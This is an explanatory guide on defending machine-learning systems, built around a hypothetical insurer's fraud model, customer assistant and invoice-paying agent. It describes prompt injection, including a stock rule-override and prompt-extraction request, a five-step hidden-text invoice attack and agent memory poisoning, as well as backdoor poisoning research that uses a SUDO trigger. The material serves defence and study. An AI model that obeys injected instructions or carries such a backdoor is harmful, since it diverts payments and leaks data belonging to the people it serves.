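# Extending Security Operations to AI and Machine-Learning Systems, and Deciding What to Fund

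## What AI systems add to a security team's work

Security professionals call the people who defend an organisation's computers the blue team. The name comes from exercises in which a red team plays the attacker, and the *blue team* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary still pairs the two. In everyday use, the term covers everyone whose job is to prevent attacks, detect them, respond to them or repair the damage, whether or not an exercise is running.

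Much of a blue team's work is routine: keeping lists of machines and software, deciding which accounts can reach which systems, searching logs for signs of intrusion, following written procedures when something goes wrong, and testing whether the defences hold. Blue teams now have to defend machine-learning systems as well. Some attacks on these systems are familiar, but others exploit what a model has learned or arrive in the text it receives, and a virus scanner may not detect them.

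### The parts of a machine-learning system

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To catch insurance fraud, a programmer could write a rule that flags any claim filed within a week of the policy's start. A data scientist would instead gather several years of past claims (the training data), each labelled honest or fraudulent, and run a program that adjusts a large set of numbers (the model weights) until the computed answers match the labels as closely as possible. This process is called training. The weights are stored in files like any other data. To use the model, the organisation runs serving software, which loads the weights, accepts requests from other programs and returns the model's output.

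*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, separates predictive AI from generative AI. A fraud model that scores claims is predictive. Generative models produce text, images or other content. The most common generative model in security work is the large language model, which receives text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the string and repeats.

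Applications built on a language model have additional parts. The prompt is all the text the model receives, and the system prompt is the part the developer writes in advance, such as an instruction to answer only questions about home insurance. Retrieval fetches documents when a question arrives and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use records that were not in its training data. Tools are functions that the surrounding software can run, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment. An AI agent runs a model and tools in a loop. The software prompts the model, carries out the action named in the output, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats these steps until the task is done.

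Most organisations start from a model that another company trained, and either rent access to it or download the weights. The blue team may then have to defend a system built around a model it cannot inspect.

A hypothetical insurer with 2,000 staff uses three kinds of AI system. System A is a fraud-scoring model that the insurer's own data scientists built and trained on past claims. System B is a customer assistant that uses a hosted model, meaning another company runs the model and the insurer sends it text over the internet. The assistant retrieves policy and customer records to answer questions and handles 40,000 conversations a day. System C is an agent that reads email from suppliers and pays their invoices.

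### The main attacks

Data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that the model later misbehaves. A fraud ring might file hundreds of small claims of one type, which the insurer pays and records as honest. At the next retraining, System A learns to score that type as safe. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that only the attacker knows. Attackers can poison models trained on web pages by buying some of the internet domains that a public dataset links to and replacing the pages.

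An organisation that downloads a model from someone else risks receiving a malicious model file. The supplier, or someone who tampered with the file in transit, may have put a backdoor in the weights or harmful code in the package around them. Retraining the model on the organisation's own data may not remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training.

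Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text, as when a customer tells System B to ignore its rules and print its system prompt. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the text in something the system will read later, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the legitimate user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden line telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview.

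Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times, usually by recording the answers and training an imitation on them. NIST instead defines it as recovering details of the model's architecture or weights. Under either definition, the attacker must be able to send queries, so a fraud model that only the insurer's claims software can reach is harder to extract than an assistant open to the public.

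Models memorise some of their training data, and an attacker can recover passages of it with the right prompts. A weaker attack, membership inference, establishes only whether a given record was in the training set. That alone can be a disclosure if the set consists of, say, injury claims. Both attacks are separate from the problem of System B showing one customer another's policy, because System B retrieves those records and the model was never trained on them.

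In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input, not the model, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. The standard demonstrations use images. In one, small alterations made a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Claimants who work out what System A flags can do something similar without mathematics, by keeping each claim just under the size that draws attention.

Agent hijacking is prompt injection against a system that can act. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes phishing emails with malicious prompts that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. System C is exposed in the same way, and an email could also instruct it to pay a new bank account. As a rough measure of severity, David C proposes the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

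### Three differences from ordinary software

**Instructions and data arrive in one stream.** Security staff who have worked on web applications tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so the entry can never run as a command.

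A language model does not separate instructions from data. The developer's rules, the customer's question and a retrieved letter all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it computes the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking some passages as data or training the model to give the system prompt priority. David C still thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection as developers did SQL injection, and advises organisations to plan for the remaining risk. Filters that look for suspicious wording cannot eliminate that risk, since an attacker can always rephrase. If a system cannot tolerate it, the system may be a poor use for a language model. The warning applies to Systems B and C, but not to a fraud model that takes in amounts, dates and categories, because such a model has no instructions to override.

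**The same input can give different outputs.** A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software usually picks among them partly at random. Two customers who ask System B the same question may get different answers, and an attack that fails once may work when repeated word for word. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence than it is in ordinary software testing. If System B gives a harmful answer in one of every 100,000 conversations on average, a test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of catching the fault. At 40,000 conversations a day, a customer would get a harmful answer every two and a half days on average.

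Fraud models normally do return the same score for the same claim, at least until someone retrains them, but they have a related difficulty. *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021) describes it, drawing on 20 interviews at 15 organisations. Companies buy these systems to find patterns that people miss, so a surprising output may be a useful finding or the result of tampering, and managers had trouble telling which. One interviewee wanted to know how an operator could tell an attack from "the system just acting up". The sample is small and predates the spread of chatbots, but newer and larger models do not make it easier to tell the two apart.

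**A flaw in learned behaviour has no simple patch.** Programmers can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by finding the faulty lines, correcting them and sending out an update, and the blue team can check which machines have installed it. Learned behaviour isn't stored in particular lines of code that a programmer can correct. Shukla and colleagues retell the story of a skin-cancer classifier that judged every picture with a ruler in it to be malignant, because doctors had put rulers in most of the pictures of malignant lesions. The classifier had picked up this association from the pictures, so there was no written rule to delete.

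The remedy is to retrain the model on new data, then check that nothing else has got worse. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, point out that retraining can be expensive or infeasible, and that it may lower performance on innocent inputs. The insurer could retrain System A, but it cannot retrain the hosted model behind System B, so it has to wait for the provider or change what surrounds the model. Even successful retraining may only make the bad behaviour rarer. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that as long as a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it.

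Blue teams already defend some software they cannot patch, such as the software in old machinery whose maker has gone out of business. With AI, this becomes normal. Musser and colleagues expected organisations to keep systems with known vulnerabilities online more often, and to focus on limiting the harm instead of removing the flaw.

### What stays the same

The three systems still depend on ordinary IT. System A's weights are files on a server. System B depends on an account with the model's provider and on a secret key that identifies the insurer to the provider. System C needs access to a mailbox and a payment system. An intruder who steals an administrator's password can copy the weights or empty the customer database without knowing anything about machine learning. The defences are the ones the blue team already runs: access control, software updates, sensible cloud settings and log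 review.

Official guidance has consistently treated AI security as an extension of ordinary security work. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) treat the model as one component among many and are meant for use alongside conventional good practice in software. Vassilev and colleagues start from the observation that AI is software and inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain. Microsoft mapped the controls of ISO 27001, a widely used international standard for information security, onto each stage of building an AI system, from data collection to incident management. It advised organisations with no working security programme to set one up before attempting the AI assessment.

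Many AI incidents need no new technique either. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) describes how Samsung engineers pasted proprietary source code into ChatGPT for help with debugging. Staff were sending confidential material to outside services long before chatbots existed.

### Extending existing processes or building new ones

Attacks on machine-learning systems predate the current wave of AI. Spammers, for example, have been trying to get past spam filters for decades. In the 2010s, more organisations began using machine learning, and a growing body of research showed how easily attackers could fool it. This raised the question of who should be responsible for the problem.

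In July 2022, a policy centre at Georgetown University and another at Stanford brought together security practitioners, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials to discuss AI vulnerabilities. The resulting report, published by Musser and colleagues in April 2023, recommended that organisations experiment with extending their existing cybersecurity processes to these vulnerabilities. The participants had in mind the shared systems for numbering known vulnerabilities, scoring their severity and disclosing them to vendors, which they judged broad enough for many AI flaws. They noted that, compared with ordinary software flaws, AI flaws are difficult to patch, depend on the particular training data, and may come and go as a model is updated. They also noted that it is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability. But they did not find these differences strong enough to justify a separate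 set of processes. They warned that assessing AI vulnerabilities takes skills that security staff do not ordinarily have, and that organisations should not give them the work without training and resources.

This was the judgement of a group of experts, and it is dated in one respect, because they met before prompt injection was a familiar idea (the term dates from 2022) and well before companies let agents pay invoices. Official advice still takes the same position. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, organises its guidelines around NIST's general cybersecurity framework and is not intended to replace existing ones. In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and partner security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026)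 also called for agent deployments to align with existing security frameworks. Agreement among so many agencies carries some weight, but it does not establish which arrangement stops more attacks.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, makes a serious case that established security frameworks fit AI systems poorly. These frameworks assume software with predictable behaviour and distinct releases, while models change continually. When an attack consists of ordinary sentences, responders have no infected laptop to isolate and no malware to delete, and they have to watch the model's behaviour over time before they can trust it again. The coalition describes an emerging discipline, MLSecOps, that combines data science with security operations. In an older Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 businesses reported that they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

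These are good arguments for new skills, new tools and additions to the response procedures. They are weaker arguments for a separate organisation, and the coalition wants MLSecOps built into standard security workflows. An attack on System C, for example, would begin with a phishing email, then hijack the model and end in payment fraud. The insurer's blue team already handles phishing and payment fraud, and a separate AI security team would see only the hijacking of the model.

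## Listing AI systems, naming owners and finding gaps in existing controls

The asset list is the first thing to extend, because a blue team cannot set permissions, collect logs or plan a response for a system it does not know about. The Coalition for Secure AI describes models hidden in single departments and dependencies that nobody has recorded. Security staff use the term "shadow AI" for tools that people use without the organisation's approval or knowledge. In a Netskope (2026) survey on AI security, 94 per cent of respondents reported gaps in their view of AI activity, and 88 per cent could not tell employees' personal AI accounts from corporate ones. Netskope sells products that monitor this activity, so its figures may run high.

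### Where to look

No single record shows every AI system, so the team has to search several and merge the results. Network and proxy logs are a convenient start because security staff usually have them already. (A proxy is a server that relays and records web traffic between staff computers and the internet.) Searching the logs for the addresses of known AI services gives a first list of which departments use which services, and often how much data they upload. The logs don't cover phones on a mobile network, and they tend to miss AI features inside approved software because that traffic goes to the same address as the product's other traffic.

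The team next checks its cloud accounts, where the monthly bill and the provider's list of resources show hosted models, rented graphics processors and storage that may contain model weights. It then searches for API keys, the secret strings programs use to identify themselves to a service. Many keys have a recognisable format, so a scanner can find them in configuration files and shared drives, and each one leads to a program and usually to the person who wrote it. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) reports that 28.4 per cent of OpenAI users and 40 per cent of those using Anthropic's development kit keep keys in insecure places. Orca sells cloud security software, and its figures may not hold for organisations in general, but they suggest the search is worth making. The team should revoke and replace any key it finds in the open, even if the system behind it is legitimate.

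Expense claims reveal subscriptions that cost too little to need approval, such as a transcription service that one claims handler pays for by card. The team searches code repositories for machine-learning libraries, model files and agent configuration files. Employees outside engineering now build small applications with AI coding tools and run them wherever they can, so some code never reaches a repository. The team finds these applications by asking the departments, and people answer more freely if the team promises that nobody will get into trouble.

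Procurement records come last because they are the least complete for this purpose. Unapproved tools often bypass both security review and purchasing, as Help Net Security's *AI is rewriting how software is built and secured* notes. The contracts are still useful for finding suppliers that have added AI to a product the organisation bought years ago, because the team can write to each supplier and ask whether it has done so.

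### What to record

The blue team needs more than a name and a web address to judge a system or act on it in an emergency. The entry for the insurer's invoice agent, System C, might read as follows.

| Field | Entry for System C |
|---|---|
| Business owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Technical owner | Lead developer, finance systems |
| Model and version | Hosted language model, with the provider's exact version name |
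| Data | Supplier emails and invoices; supplier records, including bank details; notes the agent keeps from earlier emails |
| Tools | Read and send email; look up a supplier; make a payment |
| Permissions | One service account with access to the whole accounts mailbox, all supplier records and payments to any bank account |
| Supplier | Model provider, with contract reference and security contact |
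| Consequence of failure | Money goes to a criminal; suppliers' bank details leak; genuine invoices go unpaid |

Tools and permissions need separate lines because "make a payment" could describe an agent that can pay only existing suppliers or one that can pay anyone, and most of the danger in System C comes from being able to pay anyone. The version matters because a provider can change a model's behaviour by replacing the version in use, and an investigator will want to know which version was running on the day of an incident. The business owner should write the last line, since a developer may not know what happens when an invoice goes unpaid for a month.

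### Naming owners

Two people should be accountable for each AI system. The business owner decides what the system is for and accepts the risk of running it, and the technical owner can change it or switch it off. Both should be named before an incident, because the Coalition for Secure AI reports that many organisations struggle to say who owns the risk when an AI system makes a bad decision.

*My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals by Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, and Sounil Yu, who created a widely used grid for sorting security products. Fewer than half of respondents said that their chief information security officer or central security leadership had primary accountability for AI security decisions. One in eight said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner,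 and another one in eight said that their organisation had not decided who was accountable.

Respondents in the unsettled group were about twice as likely as those whose security chief was accountable to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser takes this as a sign that many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. These figures do not show that naming an owner improves protection, because the group is small (roughly 40 people) and an organisation that has barely begun to use AI would probably have neither an owner nor any controls.

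The sample also limits what the survey can show. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser invited anyone whose job includes securing AI to answer ten questions anonymously and pass the survey on to a peer. A second invitation appeared on the blog of SANS, a security training organisation. People who follow such blogs and volunteer for such surveys have probably thought about AI security more than most, so the results may make the state of AI security look better than it is.

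Senior staff can also be mistaken about what exists. In a separate survey, SANS asked security leaders and practitioners the same question. Half of the leaders reported a formal AI risk management programme, but only 36 per cent of the practitioners did. An inventory that names owners would at least let both groups check what is in place.

### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a list of the models, datasets and software that an AI system is made from. It extends the software bill of materials, a parts list that many development teams already generate so that they can find every affected program when someone announces a flaw in a shared component. For System A, the fraud model, it would include:

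- the weights file, with its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents, which changes if anyone alters the file)
- any model that the data scientists used as a starting point, and where they got it
- the claims data, by date range and version
- the machine-learning libraries, with version numbers

The list is most useful for finding vulnerable libraries. Orca Security reports that 81 per cent of organisations with AI software packages have at least one known vulnerability rated high, and that 99.9 per cent of the alerts with an available fix remain unpatched. A team with a bill of materials can look up which of its systems contain a flawed package and patch the most important systems first.

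The list is less useful for other purposes. Few model providers disclose their training data in any detail, so the entry for a hosted model may contain only the supplier's name and a version. Its entries record only what suppliers declare. A matching hash confirms that the file is the one the supplier published, but that file may contain a backdoor (the next section covers checking model files). Vulnerability databases cover software packages far better than learned behaviour, so checking the list against them will seldom reveal a fault in the weights. The list also omits what reaches the system while it runs, including the emails that System C reads. The bill of materials should therefore be part of the inventory entry, but it cannot replace the entry.

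Development teams should automatically generate the list of a system's components each time they build or retrain it, because a list typed up once will be wrong after the next library update.

### When a supplier hosts the model

For System B, the customer assistant, the model's provider is responsible for the weights, the training data, the servers and the separation between its customers. The insurer is responsible for everything it connects to the model: the system prompt, the records available for retrieval, the API key, the tools and the staff accounts. It is also accountable to its own customers for what the assistant does. If the assistant shows one policyholder another's claim, policyholders will complain to the insurer, whichever company was at fault.

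Some duties, such as filtering harmful text and keeping logs, could be done by either or both companies, so each can easily assume that the other is doing them. The contract or the inventory entry should name one party responsible for each of these duties. If the insurer had downloaded the same model and run it on its own servers, it would also have been responsible for the servers and for protecting the weights, but it would still have known little about the training data.

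Zeltser and Yu, in *The AI Defense Matrix*, list three jobs for the customer of a hosted model: evaluating the provider, reviewing the model card and fixing the version in use. A model card is a document in which the maker describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. Standard supplier questionnaires tend to leave such matters out. The insurer could add these questions:

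- Do you train models on our prompts or documents, and how long do you keep them?
- Can we stay on one model version, and how much notice will you give before withdrawing it?
- If your product runs on an open-source model, how do you manage its versions?
- Can you give us a model card that documents the model's limitations?
- What do you do when the model produces harmful output, and whom do we call?
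- How soon will you tell us about a breach that affects our data?
- Which logs of our own use can we retrieve, and for how long?

The third, fourth and fifth questions follow the Coalition for Secure AI's advice on assessing suppliers. The answers are promises that a customer can rarely verify, although independent audit reports help with the conventional parts. A mid-sized insurer may not be able to negotiate terms with a large provider, but it can choose another provider or send less sensitive data. It should record an unsatisfactory answer as a gap.

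### Keeping the list current

An inventory goes out of date quickly if it depends on people remembering to update it. The usual remedy is to require registration before people can get something they need. At the insurer, the cloud team could refuse to issue an API key, and finance could refuse to renew a subscription, until the system has an entry and two owners. The technical owner should also have to update the entry before a tool, a data source or a new model version is added.

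These rules cover only the systems that people ask permission to use. To find the others, the team repeats the searches of logs and keys, perhaps monthly, and investigates anything that has no entry in the list. It should be ready to approve some of what it finds or offer an alternative, since employees who lose a favourite tool may keep using it on their own phones, where the proxy log won't record it. Owners confirm their entries every few months. When an owner retires a system, the team revokes its keys and closes its accounts, because an abandoned agent with a working payment account is more dangerous than one in daily use.

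### Extending a framework already in use

The inventory shows what the organisation has. A framework helps the team work out what protection is missing. Many organisations already use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide that groups security outcomes under six functions. Applied to System C, they look like this:

- Govern covers decisions about responsibility and acceptable risk, such as how large a payment the agent may make alone.
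- Identify covers knowing the assets and their risks, which is the purpose of the inventory.
- Protect covers safeguards that prevent or limit harm, such as restrictions on the agent's account.
- Detect covers noticing an attack, for example through an alert when the agent pays a bank account for the first time.
- Respond covers containing the incident, in this case by suspending the agent and asking the bank to recall the money.
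- Recover covers getting back to normal, which includes paying the genuine invoices that piled up in the meantime.

Each function divides into categories and subcategories, and each subcategory describes one outcome. NIST also publishes profiles, which prioritize these outcomes for a particular setting. The draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues has about 70 pages of tables that list the outcomes with priorities and considerations for three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. A team that wants to protect its own AI systems can start with the first focus area.

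A profile describes outcomes, while the control overlays that NIST is also developing are closer to instructions. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. Each control in the catalogue has a code, a requirement, a discussion and often a blank for the organisation to fill in. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in the blanks.

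In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which includes System A. NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, then adapts those controls to AI. It assumes that the organisation already has the "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm.

The ordinary version of control RA-05, for example, requires an organisation to scan its systems for vulnerabilities and leaves a blank for how often. Suppose the insurer has filled in "monthly". The outline proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. The new discussion extends the scope to machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change frequently, temporary computing resources and model files. The insurer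 would therefore add a scan after each retraining of System A and include the machines on which its data scientists train the model. The existing scanner would find an outdated library on those machines but not a backdoor in the model's weights, because it compares software with a list of known flaws.

The outline covers 11 controls. Six are outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation would be adding them. It rewords none of the requirements and fills in a blank only in RA-05. For the other ten, it only adds discussion, so an organisation without the baseline would get little from the overlay.

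Both projects remain unfinished. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists the profile as under review after a comment period that closed in January 2026 and three working sessions in April and May. NIST had planned a public draft of the first overlay by mid-2026, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page, last updated on 20 October, still has only the January outline. (The names changed in October because an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI.) NIST intends to complete the series in 2027 if resources allow. The volume on agents, which the insurer needs for System C, is last in the planned order.

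### Finding the gaps with the AI Defense Matrix

Until then, the AI Defense Matrix is a quicker way to look for gaps. Zeltser and Yu list eight types of AI asset as rows and the six NIST functions as columns, which gives 48 cells. They include a type of asset only if defending it takes something specific to AI, and leave the rest to ordinary security. The user marks each cell as covered, partly covered or empty.

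The marks depend on how strict the marker is. A sensible rule is to count a control only if it would act on this asset in this system and somebody can produce evidence that it is running. For example, the insurer's email filter looks for malicious links and attachments. An invoice with a sentence addressed to the model contains neither, so the filter does not count as protection for the agent's input. Under this rule, System C's marks might be as follows before any improvements. The row names follow the newer version in Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI*.

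| Asset type | Govern | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-workload platforms (the provider's servers) | Covered | Covered | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| AI coding and orchestration tools (the software that runs the agent) | Partly | Partly | Empty | Empty | Partly | Covered |
| AI-generated code | Partly | Partly | Covered | Partly | Covered | Covered |
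| AI traffic (prompts and tool calls on the network) | Partly | Covered | Partly | Partly | Covered | Covered |
| AI model | Covered | Covered | Partly | Empty | Partly | Partly |
| Training data | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Runtime AI data (emails, invoices, supplier records, the agent's notes) | Empty | Partly | Empty | Empty | Empty | Partly |
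| AI agent identities (accounts, keys and permissions) | Empty | Partly | Partly | Empty | Partly | Covered |

The insurer did not train the model, so the training data row does not apply. Of the other 42 cells, 12 are covered, 21 are partly covered and nine are empty. The provider's servers and the code are reasonably well covered because the insurer already had supplier reviews and code scanning. In the identities row, Protect is partly covered. The agent's password is in a secure vault, but its account can still pay anyone. Govern is empty because nobody has decided what the agent may do without a person's approval. In the model row, Detect is empty because nobody would notice if the provider changed the model and its behaviour shifted.

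Eight of the nine empty cells are in three rows: orchestration tools, runtime data and agent identities. Respondents to Zeltser and Yu's survey were least likely to have dedicated controls for these three types of asset. They most often named runtime data and agent identities as their biggest worry. A dedicated control means one set up specifically for that asset. An organisation that had extended an existing tool to cover its agents could have answered no, so the survey may understate the protection in place.

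Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose security tools and processes they already had. Features built into AI and cloud services came second, controls developed in-house came third, and specialised AI security products came last. AI-generated code was the most common asset. Fewer than half of the organisations that had it reported a dedicated control, yet almost nobody named it as their main worry, perhaps because their existing code scanners seemed good enough.

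Zeltser wrote for SANS that he and Yu were not certain they had grouped the grid's assets in the right way, and they have since renamed two of the rows. A count of empty cells is a poor measure of risk because some gaps matter more than others. Leaving the agent's input unprotected could cost the insurer a great deal of money, while a missing policy on coding tools might cost it nothing for years. "Covered" means only that a control exists, and a test may show that it does not work. Zeltser and Yu also maintain a catalogue of 239 products that defend AI systems, which Zeltser describes as unevenly spread across the grid. But an empty cell does not necessarily call for a purchase, and the insurer could fill several of System C's gaps by changing settings in the payment system it already owns.

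### Turning empty cells into attack scenarios

A description of how someone would use a gap to steal money is easier to discuss with the head of accounts payable than an entry like "Runtime AI data, Protect: empty", and the team can later test the description. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that is a good source of such descriptions. The July 2026 version of *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) groups attack techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in or stealing data.

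For the empty Protect cell, the relevant technique is Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), a form of indirect prompt injection. The entry mentions invoices as one carrier. Applied to System C, the scenario has five steps:

1. The attacker finds the accounts department's email address and the name of a real supplier.
2. The attacker sends an invoice in that supplier's name, with faint text telling the model to use a different bank account.
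3. The email filter finds no malicious link or attachment and delivers the message.
4. The agent's software adds the invoice to the prompt, and the model's output calls the payment tool with the attacker's account number.
5. The payment system checks that the agent's service account has permission to pay, and releases the money.

Writing the steps out shows where a control could act. The insurer has a filter at the third step, but it was built for a different attack, and the insurer has no control at the fourth. At the fifth, the payment system works as designed, because nobody configured it to treat a new bank account differently. The team can then write out the steps for other empty cells.

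| Empty cell | ATLAS technique | Scenario for System C |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identities, Detect | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Hidden text makes the agent email other suppliers' bank details to the attacker. Nobody notices, because the account sends email all day. |
| Runtime AI data, Respond | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | An email leads the agent to save a false note that a supplier has changed banks. Staff delete the email, but the note stays and redirects later payments. |
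| Orchestration tools, Protect | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | An intruder on the finance server edits the agent's settings so that a safety check no longer runs. |

ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity rating, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. Feasible techniques have worked in research, Demonstrated ones in exercises against realistic systems, and Realized ones in real attacks. In the table, the first technique is Realized and the other two are Demonstrated, so if time is limited, it makes sense for the insurer to examine the first one before the others. The rating does not estimate the probability of an attack, because it is based on what has happened somewhere and does not account for how attractive a target this insurer is.

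The ATLAS catalogue changes fast. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one recent phase of work, and a move to monthly releases. A team should note which version it used and revisit its scenarios a few times a year. It should also take technique names directly from MITRE, because secondary sources can disagree. Zeltser and Yu's cross-reference labels AML.T0053 as compromised software dependencies, but PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS entry describes the misuse of an agent's tools.

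### The gap between frameworks and working controls

The Coalition for Secure AI argues that frameworks of this kind are more useful for identifying risks than for deciding what to do about them. It says organisations that follow NIST's guidance understand their risks but often struggle to find practical measures against them. It also considers ATLAS a good record of attacks with too little on defence. Where frameworks overlap, teams lose time reconciling terms when they could be building defences.

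On the present evidence, the coalition's July 2025 objection largely holds, although MITRE has since added more than ten mitigations to ATLAS and NIST's overlays are a direct attempt to supply the missing detail. In its discussion of RA-05, NIST tells organisations to consider how to adapt their scanning tools to model files, but it doesn't name a tool or describe what a scan of such a file could find. Participants in NIST's January workshop offered ideas for more specific guidance and worked use cases (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). MITRE also has a separate catalogue of countermeasures, D3FEND, which connects attacks to defences through the files, accounts and other objects that both involve. On the D3FEND page for *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an attack close to the invoice scenario, MITRE lists no such objects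 yet and invites readers to contribute some.

The blue team therefore has to write the last step itself. For System C, "Runtime AI data, Protect" could become a task for the finance systems developer, who would configure the payment system by the end of the quarter to hold any payment from the agent to a bank account that staff have not approved. The head of accounts payable would accept the resulting delay. The task would be finished when the team sends the agent a test invoice with hidden instructions and the system holds the payment.

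## Protecting training data, model files and the build pipeline

A program's supply chain is everything that goes into it before anyone runs it: the code, packages other people wrote, the machines that assemble the parts, and the accounts that can change any of these. Blue teams usually protect it by having a second person review code changes, scanning packages for known flaws and limiting who can publish a release. A machine-learning model needs the same protection, but it also depends on training data and a file of weights, which reviewers can't check by reading the way they check code. For example, a reviewer can't tell how 10,000 new claims in the training data will change a model's answers. Most of the additional work therefore goes into recording where data and files came from and controlling who can alter them.

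The insurer does this work mainly for System A, the fraud model, because it builds that model itself. Every three months its data scientists copy about 600,000 past claims out of the claims database, retrain the model, test it and install the new version. For Systems B and C, which use hosted models, the insurer protects only the packages and gateways on its own side.

### Training data

The team starts with a provenance record for each dataset, covering where the data came from, who collected and labeled it, what was removed or corrected, and who owns it now. Labels deserve as much attention as the claims, because someone who changes "fraudulent" to "honest" on old claims poisons the data without adding a record. System A's record should therefore name everyone who can change a label.

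When the data scientists copy the training data, a script computes the copy's hash and stores it where people who can edit the data cannot edit the hash. The script computes the hash again just before training and stops if the two hashes differ. This detects changes made after the copy, but it does not detect false claims that a fraud ring filed months earlier through the ordinary claims form.

More people than necessary can often change training data, because data scientists are used to cleaning it in place. At the insurer, only the import job should be able to write to the training store. Anyone who finds an error corrects it in the claims database, which already keeps an audit trail, and then takes a new copy of the data.

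The team should review outside data before adding it to the training set. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, recommends keeping a catalogue of trusted sources and considering contract terms for data from third parties. Web pages can change between the review and the download, so the team should download the data once, hash it and train only on that copy.

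The team also needs clean copies to restore from, in storage that even an administrator cannot alter. Keeping only the last two versions is a common mistake, since poisoning can go unnoticed for a year. Claims contain personal information, so the insurer's privacy staff have to agree how long the team may keep the copies.

### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned data to attack a model trained on a larger dataset. Researchers used to describe the amount needed as a percentage of the training data, which implied that large models were safer, because even 0.1 per cent of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

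The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

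The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, with a more harmful backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

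These results are limited because gibberish is easy to teach and of little use to an attacker, and because 13 billion parameters is small compared with today's leading models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted at this first stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic also notes that the attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set, since anyone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer to add more poisoned text.

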